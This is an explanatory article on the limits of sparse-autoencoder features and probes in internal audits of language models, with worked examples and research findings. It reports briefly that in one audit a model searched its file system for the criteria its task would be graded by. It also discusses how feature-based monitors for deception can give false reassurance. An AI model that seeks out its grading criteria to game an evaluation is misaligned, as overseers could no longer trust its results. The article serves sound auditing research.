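# Interpretable features that a model does not use: a hazard in internal audits of language models

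## What an auditor reads from a sparse dictionary, and how a feature can go unused

An internal audit of a language model examines the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, rather than the answer itself. Auditors use it when they suspect that a model has a tendency its written output does not show, such as recognising when someone is testing it, or concealing something because later training taught it to. People cannot interpret the raw numbers directly, so auditors often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and most features come with a short label in English.

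When a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" becomes active just as a model misbehaves, an auditor has reason to look closer, but the feature may have played no part in the misbehaviour. A feature can have a clear label and respond to exactly the suspect topic without affecting what the model does. Much of the evidence that auditors commonly use does not show whether a feature has a causal effect.

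### From activations to features

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector at one layer for one token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest logits are the most likely to come next. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use to try out methods because it runs on a laptop, has twelve layers, and each activation has 768 numbers.

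Each of the 768 numbers tends to respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, and since only a few of them matter at any one moment, it can give each concept its own direction and let the directions overlap a little. This is possible because, as Bal (2026) notes in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a space of d dimensions holds only d perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

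An SAE tries to undo the packing. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, define (in slightly different letters) as follows:

f = σ(E x + e)

x̂ = D f + d

Here x is the activation, E and D are matrices, e and d are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets negative or weak values to zero. The vector f holds each feature's firing strength, and for any given token nearly all its entries are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each feature that fires contributes its direction, which is its column of D, multiplied by its firing strength. The dictionaries are large. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses a public one for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features at a single layer, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream.

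Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping the number of firing features small. Some SAEs do this by penalising the total firing strength, which also makes every strength too low; others keep the k largest entries of f and set the rest to zero. In either case, the objective doesn't include the model's behaviour. A direction along which activations vary may therefore get a dictionary entry because it helps the SAE copy them, even if no later layer responds to it. A feature's row of E, which determines when it fires, can also differ from its column of D, which an experimenter adds to the residual stream to test the effect of strengthening the feature.

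### How a feature gets its label

Nobody designs the features, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. Usually, auditors run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and ask a person or another language model what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, catalogues the results. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked up feature 17,491 of their dictionary there, they found the machine-written label "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", with an average score of 96 out of 100. Such a label summarises the feature's strongest examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that these examples don't show how reliably the feature fires on other text of the same sort.

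A different route to a label starts from the output. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the model and treats it as though it had already come out of the last layer:

ℓ(x) = Uᵀ LN(x)

LN is the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the vector, and U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. Researchers apply the same formula to a feature by replacing x with the feature's direction, the column Dᵢ. This ranks the tokens that the feature would promote if its direction went straight to the output. For feature 17,491, the top tokens include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". The formula skips the layers between the feature and the output, so the ranking leaves out whatever those layers would do with the feature.

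Activating text therefore describes a feature's input and the logit lens its output, and Arad and colleagues found that a feature strongly tied to one is seldom strongly tied to the other. One of their examples from Gemma 2, an open model from Google, is a feature at layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" and whose logit-lens list consists of spellings of "primary". Amplifying it barely changes the probability of those tokens. Amplifying it very strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has a logit-lens list of spellings of "hair". None of its top activating tokens appear on that list, yet amplifying it moderately produces fluent sentences that mention hair. In samples of 100 features from every layer of two Gemma models, features tied to their input predominated in the first half of the network and features tied to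 the output in the last third. Features in the layers between scored low on both measures. An auditor who looks at an early layer will thus mostly find features that describe well what the model has just read but may not describe what it is about to do.

### What an internal audit tries to establish

Developers rarely release a model without fine-tuning it, which means training it further on narrower material after its general training so that it follows instructions or suits a particular use. Fine-tuning can also give the model habits that nobody intended. An auditor tries to find out whether a fine-tuned model has such a habit, what triggers it, and what inside the model produces it. Without knowing what produces the habit, the auditor has little basis for predicting what the model will do in untested situations or for expecting a repair to hold.

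The demand for such audits has grown. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, and that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. His team at the AI company Anthropic has therefore shifted from trying to explain a network's mechanisms completely to monitoring and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

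Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes one such audit. The auditors trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being evaluated. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training, recorded the highest value each feature reached in each transcript, and flagged the transcripts in the top one per cent. An automated step grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which a feature had fired for an innocuous reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceiver in it. People read the most worrying of the remaining groups. In one transcript, the "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria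 by which its task would be graded, which it eventually found.

A feature can direct an auditor to a useful transcript without causing anything, because the transcript itself shows what the model did. The auditor needs stronger evidence to name the feature as part of the explanation, and the same holds for newer tools that don't use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models to turn an activation into a written description and back. They report using the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic also used SAE features. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) have since refined in *Circuits Updates*, identifies the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Finding a concept in a description or a readout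 shows that it is present in the activation, but not that the model acts on it.

### Four claims about a feature

"The model has a deception feature" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one meaning as evidence for another. Che and Li (2026) distinguish four claims in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*.

Association is the claim that a feature's firing tracks a concept or a behaviour. The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* makes a claim of this kind about a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Forty-three features differed reliably between responses in which the model concealed something and those in which it confessed. Some of the differences came from the deceptive training, while others reflected ways of speaking already present in the base model. *From Error Prediction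 to Causal Influence* (2026) reports a similar mixture in multiple-choice tests, where features predict a model's errors but many are also associated with the format, the topic or the arrangement of the answer choices.

Control is the claim that editing the feature by some amount, however large, changes the behaviour. Experimenters usually demonstrate it by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations and watching what the model does. Steering often pushes a feature far beyond the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs. Che and Li re-examined a published feature whose value never exceeded 31.7 on 400 ordinary questions, but the published steering pushes it to about 118. An edit that large may set off computations in later layers that the feature's ordinary values never trigger.

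A feature is sufficient for a behaviour if giving it the value it naturally takes is enough to produce the behaviour. The model uses the feature if it depends on the feature to produce the behaviour, so that removing the feature's natural value weakens the behaviour. Both sufficiency and use come in degrees, and Che and Li measure them as fractions of the difference in behaviour between two kinds of natural input. A feature is idle with respect to a behaviour if its natural values make no difference to that behaviour.

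A small piece of arithmetic keeps the four apart. Suppose that the strength of some unwanted behaviour is a number y, and that it depends on two features, a and b:

y = a + max(0, b − 5)

The second term is zero when b is 5 or less, and grows with b above 5. On neutral prompts both features are inactive (a = 0 and b = 0), so y = 0. On suspect prompts a = 3 and b = 2, so y = 3 + 0 = 3. An auditor might find b without knowing the formula or having noticed a.

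Feature b is 2 on every suspect prompt and 0 on every neutral one, so the claim of association holds without exception. The auditor then takes a neutral prompt and steers b up to 10. The behaviour appears, with y = 0 + (10 − 5) = 5, which is more than the model ever shows without steering. The claim of control therefore holds as well, and many reports would end there.

The remaining claims, that b is sufficient for the behaviour and that the model uses it, both fail. If the auditor installs the natural value, b = 2, in a neutral prompt, y stays at 0 + max(0, −3) = 0. If the auditor sets b to zero in a suspect prompt, y stays at 3 + 0 = 3. The behaviour comes entirely from a, since installing a = 3 in a neutral prompt raises y to 3, and deleting a from a suspect prompt lowers y to 0. Yet a and b are equally associated with the behaviour, because each is present on every suspect prompt and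 absent from every neutral one. More data from the same two kinds of prompt could not tell them apart, so the auditor needs to edit the features while keeping their values within the natural range.

Whether the model uses b also depends on the inputs. If b reached 8 on some prompts without intervention, deleting it there would lower y by 3, and the auditor would have to say that the model uses b on those prompts. A feature is used or idle only with respect to a particular behaviour, a particular place in the network, and a particular set of inputs. In real networks, unlike in the formula, a feature may look idle only because other features carry the same information and compensate for its loss.

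### How a feature comes to be idle

In the simplest case, the feature never fires when its concept is present. A dictionary's makers can miss this because a common check compares only directions. It counts a concept as found if some column of D points in nearly the same direction as the concept, or nearly the opposite one. Bal tested this check in a toy network small enough for the right answers to be known. The network represented 22 of 32 artificial concepts in 8 dimensions and dropped the other 10. All 22 passed the check in both a well-trained dictionary and a poor one, but the matching feature did not fire in the presence of its concept for 17 of the 22 in the poor dictionary and 2 in the well-trained one.

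The failures in the good dictionary have a geometrical cause. Two concepts that seldom occur together can lie in opposite directions along a single axis. A dictionary entry on that axis matches both under a check that ignores sign, but the encoder lets only positive values through, so the entry fires for one concept and never for the other. Steering along the axis still changes the output for both, so for the silent concept, control holds but association fails. No one yet knows how often this happens in language models. When Bal tried 83 concepts on a GPT-2 small dictionary, only seven passed the check on directions, and one of the seven was silent. Bal also describes feature absorption, a related failure that researchers have found in dictionaries for real language models, in which a general feature doesn't fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature covers them instead.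 For example, a feature for animals might not fire on dogs because the dictionary also has an entry for dogs.

A feature may also fire just as its label suggests while later layers ignore it. In the formula, any later layer could read b, but its value is below the threshold at which anything responds. In other cases, later layers may put no weight on the feature's direction at all. An auditor can calculate from the model's weights how strongly any two features connect, but the result can mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that because so many features share the same narrow residual stream, two features that never interact on real text can still have a large calculated connection, which suggests a function where there is none. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many such connections went unused across millions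 of tokens because the two features never fired together.

Finally, the model may use the feature, but for some other behaviour. A feature that helps a model understand text about fraud will also fire when the model commits fraud, and may contribute nothing to the decision. Sparse dictionaries seem prone to learning such features. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) considers a behaviour that can be worded in many ways but regularly comes with the same verbal cue, as step-by-step reasoning comes with "therefore". Because an SAE is trained to use few features, it can capture the cue and lose the more varied remainder. The resulting feature fires on reasoning, and a labeller will reasonably call it a reasoning feature, although it represents a turn of phrase.

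A feature can even suppress the behaviour that its label names. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that features for transgressive actions made those actions more likely in some contexts. In others, the features made them less likely by making the transgression more salient. The model does use these features, but an auditor who assumes that an active feature is promoting the misconduct will sometimes get the direction of its effect wrong.

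### False alarm and false reassurance

An auditor who mistakes an unused feature for one the model uses can raise a false alarm by reporting that the model relies on a suspicious internal concept when it doesn't. The "cryptographic keys" feature nearly caused a false alarm, since it was the strongest correlate of GPT-2 small's failures on a simple test, yet removing it fixed none of them. A false alarm wastes time and may lead to unnecessary retraining. If the feature is labeled "deception", it can also damage the reputation of a model that hasn't deceived anyone. But false alarms tend to be discovered, because somebody will eventually try to fix the problem by acting on the feature and see no effect.

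False reassurance is harder to catch. The unwanted behaviour is real, but the auditor finds a feature that plausibly explains it and stops searching before finding the actual cause. In the example, an auditor who has settled on b might set up a monitor that gives a warning whenever b fires. The monitor will work as long as a and b occur together. If later fine-tuning breaks the link, so that suspect prompts produce a = 3 and b = 0, the behaviour will be as strong as before, with y = 3, but the monitor will give no warning. It is worse if the developers train the model until b no longer appears and conclude from its absence that they have fixed the problem, because they will have removed the only visible sign of the problem while leaving its cause in place.

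## Evidence from labels and activating examples

A feature's label is a hypothesis about which text makes the feature fire. To test it, researchers give a language model the label and a mixture of passages on which the feature did and did not fire, then measure the fraction it sorts correctly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses fifty passages of each kind, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

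A high score is good evidence that the label is associated with the feature's activations, at least on text similar to the test passages, and that is enough for choosing which transcripts to read. But the test does not measure what the model writes next, so even a perfect score does not show whether any later layer responds to the feature. The label may also describe the wrong aspect of the text, or be accurate only for the text that the labeller saw.

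### The "cryptographic keys" feature

Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted to know why GPT-2 small sometimes fails at a simple exercise called indirect object identification. The model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave the keys to", and the right answer is "Mary". They generated 300 prompts of this sort from lists of names, places and objects. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. For each prompt they recorded how strongly every feature in their layer 8 dictionary fired over the last three tokens, and they compared failures with successes using a standard measure of effect size, Cohen's d:

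d = (m_F − m_S) / s

Here m_F and m_S are the feature's mean firing strengths on failed and successful prompts, and s is the pooled standard deviation. By convention, a d above 0.8 is a large difference. Feature 17,491, whose label is about cryptographic keys, ranked first with d = +2.93. Its mean strength was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first thought that the word "keys" activated a concept from cryptography, and that this concept interfered with the model's tracking of who received what. The behaviour seemed to fit this explanation. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts (93.3%) when the object was "the keys", and on 19 of 255 (7.5%) with the other seven objects.

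The same counts show a problem with the explanation. The feature fired on 42 failures and 3 successes, exactly as many of each as there are among the prompts that mention keys, so it gave the auditors no more information than a search for the word "keys" would have. The feature and the word search also have nearly the same AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Predicting failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" gives an AUC of ½(42/61 + 236/239), or about 0.838, and the feature's AUC was 0.839. The word also accounts for most of the other findings. In the full set, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes, but only 5 did once Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the prompts with keys, although part of that drop reflects the smaller number of failures.

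They then ran three controls. In the first, they subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 prompts and had the model answer again. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the level of the other prompts, but it fell from 6.7% (three correct answers) to 4.4% (two).

The second control compared the dictionary with the underlying activations. A simple classifier predicted failure with an AUC of 0.927 from the hundred features with the largest d, and 0.929 from the 768 raw activation values. The dictionary therefore made the signal easier to name without making it easier to detect. This result is more relevant to the dictionary's value than to the feature's role, because the raw activation already contains whatever a feature encodes, whether or not the model uses it.

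For the third control, Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the audit on five sets of prompts, including the original, each drawn with a different random seed. The trouble with keys persisted, with failure rates between 75.0% and 93.3%. Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set, and three other features each ranked first in at least one of the other four. All three had been close behind it in the original set, with d between 2.78 and 2.90, so small changes in the prompts can reorder the top features. An auditor who based an explanation on the top feature's label would have reached a different explanation with a different seed.

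The near-tie also limits what the ablation can show. The top ten features together predict failure no better than the first alone (0.837 against 0.839), which suggests that they all respond to the same word. If one is deleted, later layers could still get the word from any of the other nine. Alternatively, the damage may already have happened before layer 8, in which case the feature is a by-product and the intervention should have come earlier. Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave these possibilities open. Their measure is also coarse, because they scored only whether the model's first word was the right name. A deletion that made "Mary" more likely, but not likely enough to be the first word, would have counted as no change. The experiment does rule out the simplest explanation, that this one feature at this layer causes the failures and removing it would fix them.

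The same audit also found feature 10,036, whose label concerns granting or offering something to others. It fired more strongly on the successes (d = −1.01), as one might expect if it helped the model follow a gift from one person to another. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not test it further and put little weight on it. The evidence for it is of the same kind as the evidence for feature 17,491 before the controls.

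### The same direction in different datasets

Researchers found a version of this problem before sparse dictionaries came into use. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Each neuron is one of the 768 numbers in the layer's activation. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each dataset would have supported a clear label that was wrong for the other two.

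Neuron 221 was typical. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the sentences that most strongly activated a direction or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the randomly drawn sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which had no expected role in the model. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

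Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction will contain a cluster of related sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and the cluster changes with the dataset. Annotators also contributed, because some were much more inclined than others to see a pattern.

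Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four at once. The 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, but a small fraction of the single-dataset rate. The words that passed most often were common, such as "can", "is" and "are". This matters for an audit because an SAE's public labels usually come from general text, while the auditor applies them to very different text, such as the transcript of a model working through a programming task.

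### Labels where there was little or nothing to learn

One way to test the labels given to sparse dictionary features is to see how well they score when the model or the dictionary has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the first case. They replaced the weights of Pythia, an open family of language models, with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the resulting activations. A randomised network cannot predict text, so its features have no competent behaviour to explain. Yet in the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In small models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower.

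The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a different random vector. A random network evidently preserves enough of the differences between words for an SAE to recover them, and a labeller can describe the result accurately. But the random networks lacked abstraction. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, while most features in randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high-scoring label of the form "the word keys" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything, and a label that covers many different wordings is stronger evidence.

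Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted the dictionary instead. In the version that most closely matched a normal SAE, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction (1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are perpendicular). This allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, so training could still adjust the directions considerably. These dictionaries averaged 0.88 on the label test, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A stricter version fixed the encoder at random values, so training could set only each feature's firing threshold and the direction it contributed. About 30% of those features still scored above 0.7. Some of the restricted dictionaries' labels were quite abstract, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

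They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a problem for auditors, who usually care about rare concepts.

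*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) uses features of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. It includes a direct comparison that favours trained dictionaries over random ones and over the model's own neurons. Experts had already labelled the entry criteria of 1,000 trials with attributes such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse. For each of 167 attributes, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. The trained dictionary detected 58 attributes reasonably well, with an F1 score above 0.5 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). A random dictionary of the same size detected 19, and the model's neurons detected 5.

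Shen then had one language model name each feature. A second model, given only the name, tried to identify the passages where that feature was active.

| Names that passed, for features used to predict trial completion | Trained dictionary | Neurons | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages only | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Weakly active passages included | 25% | 7% | 4% |

These results are easier to reconcile with those of Korznikov and colleagues than they first appear, because the studies used different baselines and tests. Shen's random dictionary was entirely untrained, whereas every restricted dictionary in the other study had learned something. Including weakly active passages raises the trained dictionary's advantage over the random one from about two to one to about six to one, so tests that rely on the strongest examples miss much of what training achieves. Training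 seems to find structure that random directions miss, at least in one dictionary on one kind of text. Even so, 109 of the 167 attributes had no single trained feature that detected them well, and only 1,772 of the 11,082 features that Shen named when building the system's vocabulary had names that passed the test. Shen also cautions that the system's predictions rest on associations in past trials rather than on causes.

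### Features for "reasoning"

The more abstract the label, the more ways there are for something simpler to imitate it. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, tests this on features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. The 2026 machine-learning conference ICML published the work as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

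The paper gives a mathematical reason for suspicion. Suppose that the activation on reasoning text is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a verbal cue such as "wait", and g is a random vector that changes with the wording and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. Suppose also that the dictionary contains all of these directions. An SAE that penalises total firing strength with weight λ shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets any smaller coordinate to zero. Take a = b = 1, k − 1 = 100 and λ/2 = 0.3. The cue keeps 0.7 of its strength. The rest of the activation is on average about as long as the cue, but its length comes from a hundred coordinates with a typical size of 0.1. Very few of them reach 0.3, and less than a thousandth of the squared length survives. The argument depends on the assumption that reasoning varies in this even, scattered way. If it had a consistent direction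 of its own, that direction would survive just as the cue does.

Ma and colleagues tested whether real dictionaries behave like this in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. In each configuration, they took the 100 features with the largest d between reasoning and non-reasoning text. They inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text and measured how much the feature's activity rose. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the configuration.

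That range includes weak responses. The 14 configurations covering the paper's three main models had 1,400 candidate features, counting a feature once for each configuration in which it appeared. Inserting tokens had a large effect (d of at least 0.8) on 614 of them, a medium or small effect on 422, and a negligible effect on 364. Because each feature's category comes from the most effective of several ways of inserting tokens, some of the small effects are probably due to chance. The 614 large effects are hard to dismiss, since adding a few words to text that contains no reasoning was enough to produce them.

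Ma and colleagues used a different test for the features that had not responded. They took up to 20 from each of the same 14 configurations, 248 in total, and used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each one detected. Gemini then generated non-reasoning text meant to activate the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning meant not to. Non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it produced at least half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning text. One such text was a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay". A paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 features met the paper's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. For 236 of them, Gemini reported high confidence that the feature tracked something else, such as the opening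 phrases of a plan or the formal style of a textbook problem.

The standard is demanding. A feature fails if a capable model, given ten attempts, can separate its activity from reasoning, and many useful features with broad labels might fail too. The tests also cover only what makes a feature fire. A model could respond to "wait" by rechecking its work, in which case a feature that detects "wait" would contribute to reasoning despite being mislabeled. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that features may mix cues with aspects of reasoning, and that reasoning may depend on many features together. Their results are strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for these features, but do not establish whether the model uses them.

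### Concepts that leave their feature silent

Auditors also start with a concept, such as deception, and look for the dictionary entry whose direction is closest to it. Bal's toy network shows how this can produce a feature that never fires on the concept. With the poor dictionary, this was true of the closest matches for 17 of 22 concepts (77%), but those matches were not necessarily close. The usual check requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 features as having passed it.

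Bal later retrained both dictionaries with a more tightly controlled procedure. In the poor dictionary, 18 of the 22 concepts now had a match that passed the check, and 3 of those 18 matches were silent. In the good one, all 22 passed and 2 were silent, the same 9% as before. For the poor dictionary, 3 in 18 is therefore a fairer estimate than 77% of the share of passing matches that are silent. Both silent matches in the good dictionary had cosine similarities above 0.999, yet neither fired in 500 trials with its concept present. An auditor can catch this failure with little computation by running examples of the concept through the encoder and counting how often the feature fires.

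Searching for a concept can also lead to a feature that is not specific to it. Bal looked for 83 concepts in the same GPT-2 dictionary that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, and feature 14,149 was the closest match for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law. An auditor who named the nearest feature after each concept would have given this feature eight different labels. Most of the closest matches fell below even the relaxed threshold of 0.5 that Bal used for this search.

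### Features that depend on the training run

The set of features available for labelling depends partly on chance, because an SAE starts training from random weights and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary for the same model and data. (In the audit of GPT-2 small, the dictionary stayed the same and only the prompts varied.) Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

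Later studies show that the proportion depends heavily on how one builds the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match under another seed in a dictionary of 512 entries, compared with 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768 entries that also allowed twice as many features to fire at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the number of features that may fire on each token. About 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64, about 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. In the same paper, statistics from a single training run predicted which features were stable with an AUC of 0.869, so an auditor who has only one dictionary can still make an informed guess.

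Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, come closest to answering whether unstable features matter to the model. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of a chosen dictionary reappeared in the other 95. On average a feature reappeared in about three quarters of them, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the others or almost none. Those that almost never reappeared tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy by reading their labels alone. Removing unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones because unstable features fire less often.

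Unstable features may still matter in an audit. The measure of harm was an average over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare cases of misconduct would hardly affect it. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of one dictionary, taken together, cover much the same region of the activation space as those of another. The information in that region is reproducible, but each training run divides it up differently. An auditor who deletes one such feature removes only the share of the information that the run assigned to it, and the behaviour may continue because the rest remains.

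## Evidence from probes that decode a property

Probing starts with a concept, whereas labelling starts with a feature and looks for the concept it responds to. To probe a model, an auditor chooses a property, such as whether a statement is deceptive, and tests whether a classifier can predict it from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, researchers call the property decodable, but this does not show that the model uses it.

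### How a probe works

To train a probe for deception, auditors collect texts that they have already labelled deceptive or honest, run the model on them, and save the activation x at one layer, often for the last token. They then fit a classifier, most commonly a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + c)))

Here p is the predicted probability that the text is deceptive, w is a direction with one weight for each number in x, and c is a constant. Training adjusts w and c to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the deceptive texts and −log(1 − p) over the honest ones. The language model stays fixed. Auditors then measure the probe's accuracy or AUC on texts not used in training.

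A dictionary feature used as a detector does almost the same calculation as a linear probe, with the feature's encoder row as the weight vector w. It is therefore a probe with a single input, except that the SAE was trained without the labels. The auditor finds the direction by searching the dictionary for the feature that best separates the two groups of texts.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this search on many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using a 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC was 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase. Another feature identified headlines published during the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782, although it responds to strings of numbers. A feature can thus score well because of an accident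 of the dataset, which is a separate problem from whether the model uses the feature.

### From "decodable" to "used"

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the usual inference the decoder's dictum: if a classifier can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents the information. They reconstruct the reasoning behind it, which for a language model would go roughly as follows:

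1. A probe predicts the property on new inputs, so the activations carry information about it.
2. If the model represents a property, there must be some way to decode it.
3. An activation represents a property if it carries information about it in a form that the rest of the model can use.
4. Later layers read activations much as a linear probe does, so whatever a linear probe can extract is in a usable form.
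5. The model therefore represents the property and, many readers add, uses it.

Representation may well imply decodability, but an auditor who starts with decodability needs the converse. The argument from decodability to representation depends on the later layers resembling the probe, and Ritchie and colleagues reject the equivalent assumption about brains. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because the classifiers exploit any combination of inputs that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain exploits the same one. Ritchie and colleagues cite an experiment by Seymour and colleagues in which a classifier scored 86% on signals from the primary visual cortex and 65% on signals from V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. Poor decoding is also weak evidence that a property is absent. Face identity could not be decoded from scans of a region in macaques where recordings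 from single neurons showed it strongly.

The assumption is more plausible for transformers, because auditors have the exact activations instead of a blurred scan, and each layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by matrices. But a probe can read any direction in the space, including those that a later layer's weights ignore. Even when a property is encoded in a form that later layers could use, they may not use it. In the earlier arithmetic example, a probe could read feature b perfectly even though the model does not use it.

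### Whether the probe did the work

Even the modest claim that the activations carry the property needs a check, because a flexible classifier can learn a task largely by memorising it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised one for ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they made a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

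selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The real-task accuracies are almost identical, but the probe with the large hidden layer could learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. On a second task, finding the word that another word depends on grammatically, a probe of that kind did slightly better with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

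Later work disputed what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag in the control task, so a lookup table is the best solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting reached 74.48% on a control task. By that measure the probe is unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Because the random tags depend only on the word, an activation that preserves the word's identity already contains much of what a probe needs to predict them.

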